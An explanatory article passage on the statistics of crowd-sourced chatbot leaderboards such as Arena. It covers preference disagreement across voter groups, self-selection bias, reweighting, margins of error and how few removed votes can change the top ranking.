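Haghtalab and colleagues measure this kind of failure with a condition called local stability, taken from research on electing committees. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if there is no excluded model that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model on it. The idea is that when a list has five places and a fifth of users agree on a model, they can reasonably expect to see it there. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on are all locally stable.

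In the split population, the top two pass because the 40% who prefer F to both are fewer than half. The top three fail because 40% is more than a third, and the top five fail because 40% is twice the limit of 20%.

To test Arena's method, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters from a public set of its 2025 votes. They used the 20 highest-scoring models and the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category represented a bloc of voters, sized in proportion to the category's votes, and its Bradley–Terry ranking served as the bloc's typical order. Individual voters departed from that order at random, by an amount set by a parameter φ (phi) between 0 and 1.

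With little variation inside the blocs (φ = 0.1), the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed at the top four and the top five. With more variation (φ = 0.5), it failed only at the top five. At φ = 0.9, where the blocs nearly disappear, it passed at every cutoff.

These voters preferred an early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked sixth. It ranked first in two categories that made up 17% and 13% of the simulated population, so roughly 30% of voters preferred it to all five models above it. That exceeds the limits of 25% for a list of four and 20% for a list of five.

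These voters lost little in practice. The second choices in the two categories were the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o, which held first and second place in the overall ranking. Local stability counts how many people miss their favourite but does not measure how much worse their next option is. The blocs are also types of prompt rather than groups of people, so someone who writes both code and short stories belongs to more than one. The simulation shows that Arena's categories differ enough to violate the condition, but it does not identify a community of users whose preferences the ranking leaves out.

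Haghtalab and colleagues propose an alternative that builds a list in rounds. The method picks models that suit many users, sets aside the users who are now well served, and picks the next models for those who remain. They tried two versions, and both passed at every cutoff in the simulations. With φ = 0.1, the two versions moved the Gemini preview up to second or third place, which put two releases of the same model near the top.

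The case for the method depends on these simulations. The proved guarantee for a single shortlist allows an excluded group about 16 times larger than the limit, so it rules out nothing when the list has 16 or fewer models. The method needs more from each voter than Arena gets. In sample runs, one version needed 24 comparisons from a typical user and at most 95, while the other needed 5 and at most 45. The site would also have to choose each pair based on the user's earlier answers.

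### Do speakers of different languages disagree?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disagreement in real votes, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues simulated it. They analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and prompts in 116 languages. They conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading because it combines votes from language groups that agree internally but conflict with each other.

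Their first piece of evidence is that most decisive votes cancel out, because a vote for B over A often offsets a vote for A over B. They put the share of cancelled votes at 72.28% in the body of the paper and at nearly two-thirds in the abstract. Neither figure shows that voters have different tastes. If every voter had the same 57% chance of choosing A, 100 votes would split about 57 to 43, and about 86 of them would cancel.

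A cancellation rate of 72% means that the average split was about 64 to 36, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Moondra and colleagues' overall scores run from 867 to 1144, so two models picked at random might differ by about 80 points. Chance also makes splits in small samples look more lopsided than the underlying odds. So if every voter had the same odds of preferring one model to another, the cancellation rate would be not far from the one observed.

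In May 2026, 50 points separated first and fiftieth place on Arena's website. Under the usual formula for converting points, that lead implies that the first-place model would beat the fiftieth 57% of the time. Moondra and colleagues give 53% because they use e (about 2.718) in place of 10 in the formula. Their other results fit the usual formula better. They report that the overall ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in about 10% of votes, but with e in the formula, a 70% chance would require a lead of 339 points, more than separates the best of their 52 models from the worst. They also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable because the win rate is low, but enough votes can separate 57% from 50% with confidence.

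The main evidence that voters within a language agree with each other is that scores spread out much further when Moondra and colleagues fit a separate ranking to each language or language family. They report spreads up to 100 times as wide as in the overall ranking. A hundredfold increase would put more than 27,000 points between the best and worst models, which implies odds of about 10^69 to 1 that the best would beat the worst, more than any set of human votes could support.

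But small samples can produce them. Moondra and colleagues fitted a ranking to any group with at least 50 votes. Fifty votes on 52 models give each model about two battles. If voters flipped coins, a model with two battles would win both or lose both half the time. When a model wins all its battles, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best and the fitting software stops at an arbitrary large number. Some models in a small group are never compared, even indirectly through other models. For Italian creative writing, Moondra and colleagues note that one vote put Llama 4 Maverick above GPT-4.1 mini and another put o3 above Nova. No votes linked the two pairs, but the fit still ranked all four models.

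A fair test would compare each language group with a random group of the same size. Moondra and colleagues included random groups, whose scores spread much less, but they don't report the sizes of these groups. Rankings by task combine all languages, so they usually use many more votes, and they behaved much like the overall ranking. One would expect that pattern if the spread came from the number of votes rather than from shared taste.

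Another check would be to test each ranking on votes left out of the fit, because a ranking that only reflects noise predicts new votes badly. Moondra and colleagues instead scored each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to. A fit with 51 differences in strength to adjust can come close to reproducing 50 votes without predicting new ones well. The wide spreads are therefore weak evidence that speakers of a language agree with each other.

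Their proposed remedy has a similar problem. They look for a small portfolio of rankings such that, for nearly every vote, at least one ranking gave the winner a good chance. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But five rankings that confidently picked winners by coin flip would cover 1 − (1/2)^5, or about 97%. One of the five-ranking portfolios contains rankings for Thai, Dutch creative prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions requiring specialist knowledge. These seem unlikely to be the five main tastes of Arena's voters, and a user couldn't know beforehand which ranking applied to her.

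*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that language matters. It also divides Arena votes by the language of the prompt, but tests the results on a held-out 20% of votes. Some preferences reversed between languages. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random favoured different models 42% to 47% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did much better against Claude Opus 4 (in its "thinking" version) on non-English prompts than on English ones, although Claude was stronger overall. These pairs were picked because they showed the most disagreement, so they are weak evidence about a typical pair.

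Khalaf and colleagues then looked for a mix of models that would serve all the language groups. They started with the maximal lottery, which picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no single model beats the random pick more than half of the time. On the pooled votes, it always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they instead maximised the win rate in the worst-served language group, the mix included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, mixes of this kind raised the win rate of the worst-served groups and modestly lowered that of the best-served ones. The differences between languages therefore also appear in new votes, though they look much smaller than Moondra and colleagues suggest.

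### Rankings for narrower purposes

Khalaf and colleagues' mix is useful to a company that can offer several models. Someone who wants a single model for a known purpose would do better with a ranking based on votes on similar prompts. Arena offered more than 20 such rankings by October 2024, including ones for coding and for French, according to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024).

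The number of votes limits how narrowly rankings can be divided by topic. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounted for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, and hence around a million votes in total. Arena's November 2026 table is based on 9.2 million votes. If SQL's share were still 0.6%, about 55,000 of those would be on SQL, though they would have to cover many more models. Narrowing the topic further, for example to joining tables in SQL, would soon leave too few votes again.

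Frick and colleagues, who include founders of Arena, trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for every chatbot on that prompt alone. This avoids dividing up the votes. The model learns from similar prompts, so votes on other database questions can inform its scores for a request about joining tables. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes on 130 chatbots.

The prompt-specific scores predicted 41,507 votes left out of the training much better than the single ranking did. This improvement was several times as large as the single ranking's improvement over a predictor that ignored which models were competing. Differences between prompts therefore account for much of what looks like noise in the overall ranking.

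A test on Arena in January 2025 gives a clearer measure of the practical benefit. Frick and colleagues entered a router, a system that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 chatbots has the highest predicted score for it. Versions of the router took part in 8,616 battles. The best one scored 1389 points, against 1364 for the strongest single chatbot, an experimental version of Gemini. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. When each system was judged by its weakest category, the router led by 51 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. So a user who always chose the top-ranked chatbot would have lost fairly little on average, but more on the kinds of prompt where that chatbot was weak.

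Prompt-specific scores are still averages over voters. If one person wants a three-line summary of an article and another wants three pages, their prompts may not show the difference. Their earlier prompts might, and Frick and colleagues suggest combining the scores over a person's chat history to make a personal ranking. In their tests on whole categories, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one fitted to the category's votes.

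### The case for an average

A single ranking is defensible if people read it as an average. The Borda count measures how often a model would beat a randomly chosen rival, over the voters and prompts in the data. That is useful to a company that must pick one chatbot for a large and mixed group of customers. In the split population, any rule that names one winner will disappoint either 40% or 60% of users, and the Bradley–Terry winner disappoints the 40%.

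Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average satisfaction if each model's appeal varies between voters in the same way and independently of the other models' appeal. These conditions are plausible when disagreement comes from many small differences in taste. They fail when a model is made for a particular group. For example, a few voters might highly value a model trained mainly on Polish, while most would have no use for it. Even then, discounting intense preferences is not always a fault, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

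People who disagree about individual answers may still agree on the overall ranking. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), raters often disagreed about which of a model's arguments were persuasive, but groups divided by age, gender and politics ranked the models in nearly the same order. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, found only small differences in rank among people aged 25 to 64. Larger differences appeared only in groups with fewer than 200 evaluations each, where chance could explain them.

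The agreement is weaker across age groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences are sampling error, since even groups with identical tastes would not produce identical rankings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did steadily better as voters' age increased, and it came first among older people in both regions studied. An average that includes few older people would understate how much older people like the model.

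## Whom do the voters and their prompts represent?

Arena's rankings describe only the preferences of the people who vote, and those people select themselves. A person has to hear of the site, visit it, think of something to ask, and bother to vote on the answers. Some people vote many times. This self-selection distorts a ranking if people who prefer one model are more likely than others to vote, or vote more often.

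### Who takes part

In its 2024 paper, LMSYS counted about 90,000 voters but gave no data on their age, education or occupation. It expected them to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" eager to try the latest models. The site usually collected 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when LMSYS added models or updated the leaderboard. Some voters were evidently following AI news, as hobbyists and researchers would.

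Most visitors did not vote. LMSYS estimated that more than a million people had visited by March 2024, over ten times the number who had voted by January. Many may have come only to chat for free with a model of their choice. The company's totals up to June 2026 amount to one vote for every eight or nine conversations. That ratio doesn't show how often people skip a vote, because many conversations had no option to vote. Skipping could still affect the ranking, because someone who gives up on two long answers about tax law adds nothing to the scores, while someone who quickly picks the better of two jokes adds a full vote.

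More recent figures give the size of the crowd but not its make-up. LMArena (2026) reported 60 million conversations a month in January. Arena's FAQ lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among the participants but gives no proportions. The French government's arena has a similar crowd. According to *compar:IA* (2026), its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and publicity through educational and institutional networks reinforces this.

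Arena lets people vote as often as they like, so a small group of very active voters can have their preferences counted many times even though the average number of votes per person is low.

Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, which it considers arbitrary. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS tested a filter of this kind that compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test covered 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. A strict setting caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. If the current filter works in a similar way, it may also remove votes from some sincere users with unusual tastes.

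### What they ask

In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each accounted for less than 2%. Since some preferences differ between languages, a ranking based on this mix mostly reflects how well models answer in English.

The prompts covered varied topics. LMSYS sorted them into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest contained only about 1% of the prompts. A varied set of prompts can still over-represent some topics.

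LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, published in April 2025, measures how often people repeated prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It counts two prompts as duplicates if the similarity between a language model's numerical representations of them exceeds a threshold, which was chosen by reading examples. By this measure, about 75% of each day's prompts did not duplicate any prompt from an earlier day.

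Many of the repeats were greetings or tests. Variations on "hi" made up 2.1% of the data. Other common prompts were questions that language models are known to get wrong, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. People entered these more often when a new model came out. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the share of new prompts fell sharply.

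People also reuse their own prompts, voting on one pair of models and then putting the same question to the next pair. Leaving out repeats by the same user on the same day raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Arena welcomes this habit because one person then judges several pairs of models on the same question, which should make the votes more consistent. But repeating a prompt also gives that person's question and tastes more weight.

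Arena de-duplicates greetings when it calculates the final rankings, so that "hi" does not count thousands of times. In January 2026 it extended de-duplication to the text-to-image and video leaderboards. De-duplication cannot remove a trick question that only one visitor thought of. *compar:IA* suggests that arenas encourage such questions, because visitors who know they are comparing models may write short, simple prompts to test them instead of bringing real tasks. compar:IA's publicity may also have led people to ask more about French language and culture than they would in daily life.

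### Why more votes do not remove the bias

One might hope that these distortions would average out over millions of votes. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that shows why they need not. Suppose every chatbot user has a settled preference between models A and B, and we want to know what share prefer A. If only some of them vote, the share among voters differs from the share among all users by

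error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of users who vote. The spread of opinion, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for users who prefer A and 0 for everyone else. It is 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided and smaller when most users agree. The correlation between voting and preferring A, ρ (rho), is measured across all users, including those who never vote.

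The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people report their preferences honestly. Random sampling keeps the correlation close to zero, typically about 0.00003 in size for a population of a billion. Among volunteers it can be much larger, because they aren't selected at random.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a billion chatbot users are evenly divided between A and B, 5 million of them vote, and the correlation is 0.005. Then f is also 0.005, and the middle term is √(0.995/0.005), or about 14.1. The error is 0.005 × 14.1 × 0.5, or about 0.035, so A wins 53.5% of the votes instead of 50%. This gives A a false lead of about 25 points on Arena's scale, more than three times the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

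A simple random sample of n people would have a typical error of 0.5/√n, which equals 0.035 when n is about 200. The 5 million votes are therefore worth a random sample of about 200. In general, the equivalent sample size is approximately

f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The usual margin of error for 5 million votes would be only ±0.04 percentage points, so the resulting interval would lie far from the true value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

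When so few people take part, a correlation of 0.005 reflects a noticeable difference in behaviour. In the example, about 5.35 of every 1,000 people who prefer A vote, compared with 4.65 of every 1,000 who prefer B, so A's supporters are about 15% more likely to vote. If the site grew to 20 million voters and A's supporters were still about 15% more likely to vote, A would still win 53.5% of the votes. The correlation would double to about 0.01, which would cancel the benefit of the larger sample.

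Nobody knows how strongly voting on Arena correlates with preferring one model over another. The votes can't be used to estimate this, because the data include only people who voted. Pollsters can compare their samples with election results. Meng used a large online survey from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

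No election would reveal what all chatbot users prefer, and a figure from political polling may not apply to chatbots. If the correlation in the example were 0.0005, the 5 million votes would be as accurate as about 20,000 randomly sampled ones, and A's false lead would be only 2 or 3 points. The formula shows how much error the published margins could leave out, but not the actual amount.

It also simplifies the problem by giving each person one opinion and one vote. On Arena, a person's preference depends on the prompt, so both the people and the prompts have to be representative.

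### Biases that cancel

Self-selection affects the ranking only if it is related to how voters choose between models. If Arena's voters were stricter than other people, but equally strict with models A and B, the order would not change. Likewise, having many programmers among the voters could change the order only if programmers compared A and B differently from other users.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that voters' standards change over time. They studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

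Both returning and new voters became harsher. Chen and colleagues tracked voters using identifiers based on network addresses, which a household or office can share, so an identifier doesn't always represent one person. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The increase in "both are bad" votes appeared in every major language and remained after they adjusted for prompt difficulty. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's expectations rose as AI in general improved.

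The voters' choices between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, with an estimated change of 0.00 percentage points a month (standard error 0.13). Voters became harder to please over those months without changing which of two models they preferred. This is reassuring about comparisons over time, but it doesn't show that people who never visit Arena would prefer the same models.

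### What happens when researchers choose the raters

Two projects recruited specific groups of raters instead of waiting for volunteers, both through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was designed to include people from many countries. It combined samples matched to the censuses of the UK and the US with smaller samples from 33 country-specific studies. Prolific's own HUMAINE leaderboard, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, set quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the UK and the US.

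| | Arena, January 2024 | PRISM | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 90,000 volunteers | 1,500 paid participants | 23,404 paid participants |
| Location | Anywhere | Born in 75 countries | UK and US |
| Models | 50 | 21 | 28 |
| Topics | Free choice | Free choice for a third of conversations; the rest about values or controversies | Free choice |
| Length of conversation | 1.3 turns on average | 3.4 turns on average | 6 turns (median) |

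PRISM's participants were less likely to be enthusiasts. About 10% were not familiar with language models at all, and only 7% used them every day. In each conversation, participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues turned these ratings into pairwise wins and ranked the models.

Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of 21 models changed depending on which participants they included. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are large, but they are among the biggest in the study, and chance probably accounts for part of them. At least 600 of the 1,500 participants belonged to the UK and US samples, which left at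 most 900 for the rest of the world. Random groups of 100 participants also gave noisy results, with no clear favourite among the top ten models.

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, while Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did significantly better. This is weak evidence about the effect of the voters, because the tasks differed too. The researchers steered most PRISM conversations towards values or controversies and told the models to limit answers to 50 words. Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and raters gave lower scores to answers that declined to engage. The GPT models might therefore have dropped even if Arena's own voters had taken part.

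HUMAINE is easier to compare with Arena because participants chose their own topics. Its rankings differed most between age groups. The clearest example was Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. An arena with mostly young visitors would rank this model higher than the public as a whole would.

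Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons among 28 models. That is only about 130 to 190 per model, so a shift of a place or two could easily be chance. First place was more secure. After adjusting the results to census data, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also led Arena's rankings in May 2025, so a volunteer crowd and a recruited one can agree on a clear leader even if models in the middle of the list move by several places.

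Kirk and colleagues also tested how well a small group could choose one model for everyone. They drew groups at random from PRISM's UK and US participants, took each group's highest-rated model, and checked how the wider population had rated it. For the US population, groups of 100 men tended to make worse choices than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white.

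### The case for volunteers

Even the right participants may not make realistic requests. Someone who visits Arena with a broken spreadsheet wants it fixed and will probably notice if an answer doesn't help, whereas a paid participant has to think of something to discuss. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help. Yet 27% of PRISM participants who had used language models said they used them for help with programming. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts conversations and the other counts people, but few people probably bring their work to a 15-minute paid study. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that paid raters may have different incentives from the wider population.

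LMArena's chief executive made a similar argument for Arena in the company's January 2026 funding announcement, saying that measuring the usefulness of AI requires putting it in the hands of real users. On most of Arena's leaderboards, people vote on responses to their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. The video leaderboard used to count votes from other members of Arena's online community, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

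Volunteers can also be careful. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small arena that ran for four days, both online and at a conference on language models. Its organisers mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. However, an off-topic answer is easy to spot, and conference visitors may be unusually attentive. Most paid raters appear to make an effort too. HUMAINE's automatic monitor warned participants about careless messages, and fewer than 1.6% of them were removed as a result.

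Arena now turns direct chats into battles, and these would provide the strongest evidence that its users make realistic requests. People in these chats came to use one model rather than compare two, so their prompts are less likely to be tests. But Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The second bias may arise because people who choose a company's chatbot like its style, or because an answer reads better when it follows similar ones. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry calculation to keep the biases from affecting the models' scores.

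Using volunteers is also cheaper. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, or about £2.25 per comparison. At that rate, the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's November 2026 text table would have cost more than £20 million. Prolific sells access to paid participants and Arena sells evaluations based on volunteers, so each has a commercial interest in defending its own approach.

### What reweighting could repair

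Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Suppose people over 55 cast 10% of an arena's votes but make up 30% of chatbot users. They choose model A over model B 40% of the time, and younger people choose A 60% of the time. A gets 58% of the raw votes, a lead of 56 Elo points. Counting each older person's vote three times and each younger person's about 0.78 times reduces A's share to 54% and its lead to 28 Elo points.

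The correction works if older people who vote have the same preferences as older people who don't. It would fail if most of the site's older visitors were retired engineers. Meng warns that weighting often reduces bias but rarely removes it, because no one knows exactly how likely each person was to take part. Unequal weights also make the result less precise. In his formula, 1 − f becomes 1 − f + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, CV² is 0.44, which makes the margin of error about 20% wider.

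Small groups are a particular problem because they cast few votes. In the part of a later HUMAINE dataset that Khalaf and colleagues analysed, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest only 1,392, an average of about 13 for each pair of the 15 models they included. To deal with this, HUMAINE's own analysis estimates how each group's preferences differ from the overall result and pulls estimates based on little data towards that result. It then weights the groups by their share of the census population, so the ranking represents British and American residents, including those who never use a chatbot.

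Arena doesn't weight its voters to match any population. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a reweighting that corrects only for how often the site shows each model. To weight voters by age or occupation, Arena would have to ask for those details, and some voters might leave rather than answer.

Prompts are easier to reweight than voters, because Arena can sort them by language, topic and difficulty without asking voters about themselves. In November 2025 it classed about a third of prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level, and introduced separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including law, medicine and business. A company could weight such rankings by the mix of its own customers' requests, or use prompt-specific scores like those Frick and colleagues developed. This would help a law firm whose questions are rare on Arena, as long as the people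 who ask legal questions there want the same things from an answer as the firm's lawyers do.

Weighting cannot make up for requests that people never enter. Arena advises visitors to leave out sensitive information, and it may share their conversations with model developers or publish them in research datasets after removing identifying details, so a doctor with a patient's notes or a manager with an unsigned contract has good reason to use another service.

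## How many votes would it take to change the order?

Even if the voters were perfectly representative, the ranking would depend partly on luck. A handful of votes could reverse the smallest leads, but a thousand false votes would not reverse the largest.

### How large the margins are

A rough formula gives the margin of error for a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents. The usual 95% margin on its share of wins is about 98/√n percentage points. Near an even split, each percentage point is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the margin on the score is about

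680 / √n points

For Gemini 4 Argon, which had 4,892 votes in the October 2026 text table, the formula gives a margin of ±9.7, and the published margin was ±9. For the high-effort version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had 79,415 votes, it gives ±2.4, and the published margin was ±3. Ties make the real margins smaller than the formula's, and Arena's reweighting makes them larger. Halving a margin takes four times as many votes.

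Until July 2025, Arena calculated its margins by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a random set of votes from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated all the scores. The spread of the results gave the margin. Arena then switched to a direct formula, which gave almost the same margins with a fraction of the computing. LMSYS had already chosen such a formula, the sandwich estimator, in its 2024 paper, but the leaderboard evidently kept bootstrapping for another year. Along with the direct formula, Arena introduced a new reweighting scheme, which widened the margins and so produced more ties.

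A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so among 427 models about 21 intervals would be wrong, and nobody would know which. Statisticians can instead make the intervals wide enough that all of them are probably right at once. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that the width needed depends on the claim. Placing one model takes 426 comparisons, one with each rival, while placing every model takes all 90,951. A crude correction, which divides the 5% risk of error equally among the comparisons, makes the intervals about twice as wide for one model and 2.6 times as wide for the whole list. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses simultaneous intervals to certify, for example, that a model is in the top five if the worst rank the intervals allow is fifth or better.

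LMSYS's 2024 method also used simultaneous intervals, so that with high probability no model would be placed below its true rank. The October 2026 margins are about the size the formula gives for one model at a time, so ranks based on them don't have the same guarantee.

### What the October table can separate

Arena works out the rank spread beside each model's rank by comparing the models' ranges. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Older leaderboards used only the best possible rank, so several models could share a rank. Under that rule, the models in places two to eight in October would all have been second.

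The table applies the current rule to the rounded scores that IT之家 published, counting only the top ten models.

| Model | Score | Range | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 ±9 | 1516–1534 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ±8 | 1499–1515 | 2–9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 1504 ±3 | 1501–1507 | 2–7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 1500–1508 | 2–8 |

To compare two particular models, it is better to calculate a margin for the difference between their scores. If the errors in the scores are independent, that margin is

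√(margin of A² + margin of B²)

The margin of error for the gap between Argon and Opus 5.5 is √(81 + 64), or about 12 points, so Argon's lead is 18 ± 12 points. The lead is probably real, but it corresponds to a win rate of only 52.6%, and the votes are compatible with anything from 50.9% to 54.3%.

For second place, however, Opus 5.5 leads the high-effort Opus 4.6 by only 3 ±9 points, so the votes don't show which is better. By the formula above, each model would need about 100,000 votes to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 3 points, and Opus 5.5 had 6,272. Even if the 3-point lead were real, Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 4.6 only 50.4% of the time.

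Two models' score ranges can overlap even when the difference between their scores is larger than its margin of error. Fable 5's range overlaps with that of the standard version of Opus 4.6, which was seventh with 1498 ±3, but the difference between them is 6 ±5 points. Arena's definition of a tie is even looser, because it only requires two models' rank spreads to overlap. The standard version of Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1494 ±4 but could have ranked as high as fifth, so it counts as tied with the high-effort Opus 4.6, whose spread runs from second to seventh. Yet those two models are 10 ±5 points apart, and their score ranges don't overlap.

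On leaderboards with fewer votes, fewer models have clearly different scores. Argon also led the October coding table, with 1562 ±17 points from 1,233 votes, but its range overlapped those of the next ten models.

These margins suit a reader who picked one pair to compare before seeing the results. To be 95% sure of all of Argon's comparisons at once, a reader needs margins about twice as wide, by the crude correction. Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 in the text table then becomes 18 ±24 points, so its first place is no longer certain.

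### Why the top score tends to be too high

A model can rank first because it is good, because it was lucky in the votes it received, or both. The top score in a long list therefore tends to be an overestimate, even if each score is unbiased on its own.

If ten models are equally strong and each score has a margin of ±9 points, the highest score will on average be about 7 points too high, and the leaderboard will show one model in the lead although all ten are equal. If one model is far ahead, luck has little to do with its position and the overestimate is small. The overestimate matters more near the top of Arena's table, where many models are within a few points of each other.

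New models are especially prone to this because they have few votes. Arena added Argon to the text leaderboard on 30 September 2026, less than three weeks before the October table. By 22 November its score had fallen from 1525 to 1520. The drop is consistent with a lucky start, but 5 points is also well within the original margin.

### Removing a few votes

Sampling error describes how a score would vary across many sets of votes. A separate question is whether the result from a single set depends on a few unusual votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then deleted the most influential votes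 and recalculated the scores to check that the order had changed. This check ensures that any reversal they report is real, though the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo out of first place and put the November 2023 version there. In both of the removed votes, the November version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five.

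Upsets have the most influence because each vote affects a score in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. A loss to an equal opponent leaves a model half a win below the Bradley–Terry prediction, while a loss to a very weak one leaves it almost a whole win below. For a model with 5,000 votes, mostly against similar opponents, deleting an ordinary loss adds about 0.07 points, and deleting the most surprising loss adds no more than about 0.14. Two deletions can therefore reverse a gap of at most a few tenths of a point. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, with a gap smaller than any reasonable margin of error.

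Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that if first place depends on two or three votes, one can't assume the winner will consistently do better in use. She is right, but the same would be true of two models whose scores were a few tenths of a point apart, even if their order didn't depend on any particular vote.

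Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random, which is closer to ordinary sampling error. Random deletion would rarely expose the weakness that a worst-case search finds. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97.

Taking margins of error into account made first place harder to change, but not impossible. When Huang and colleagues used the older rule, which lets models with overlapping intervals share a rank, they had to delete 29 votes to bring another model into first place.

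They repeated the search on other votes, including those for MT-bench, a set of 80 written questions whose answers experts compared.

| Source of votes | Deletions that changed the top model | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for building web pages | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
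| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

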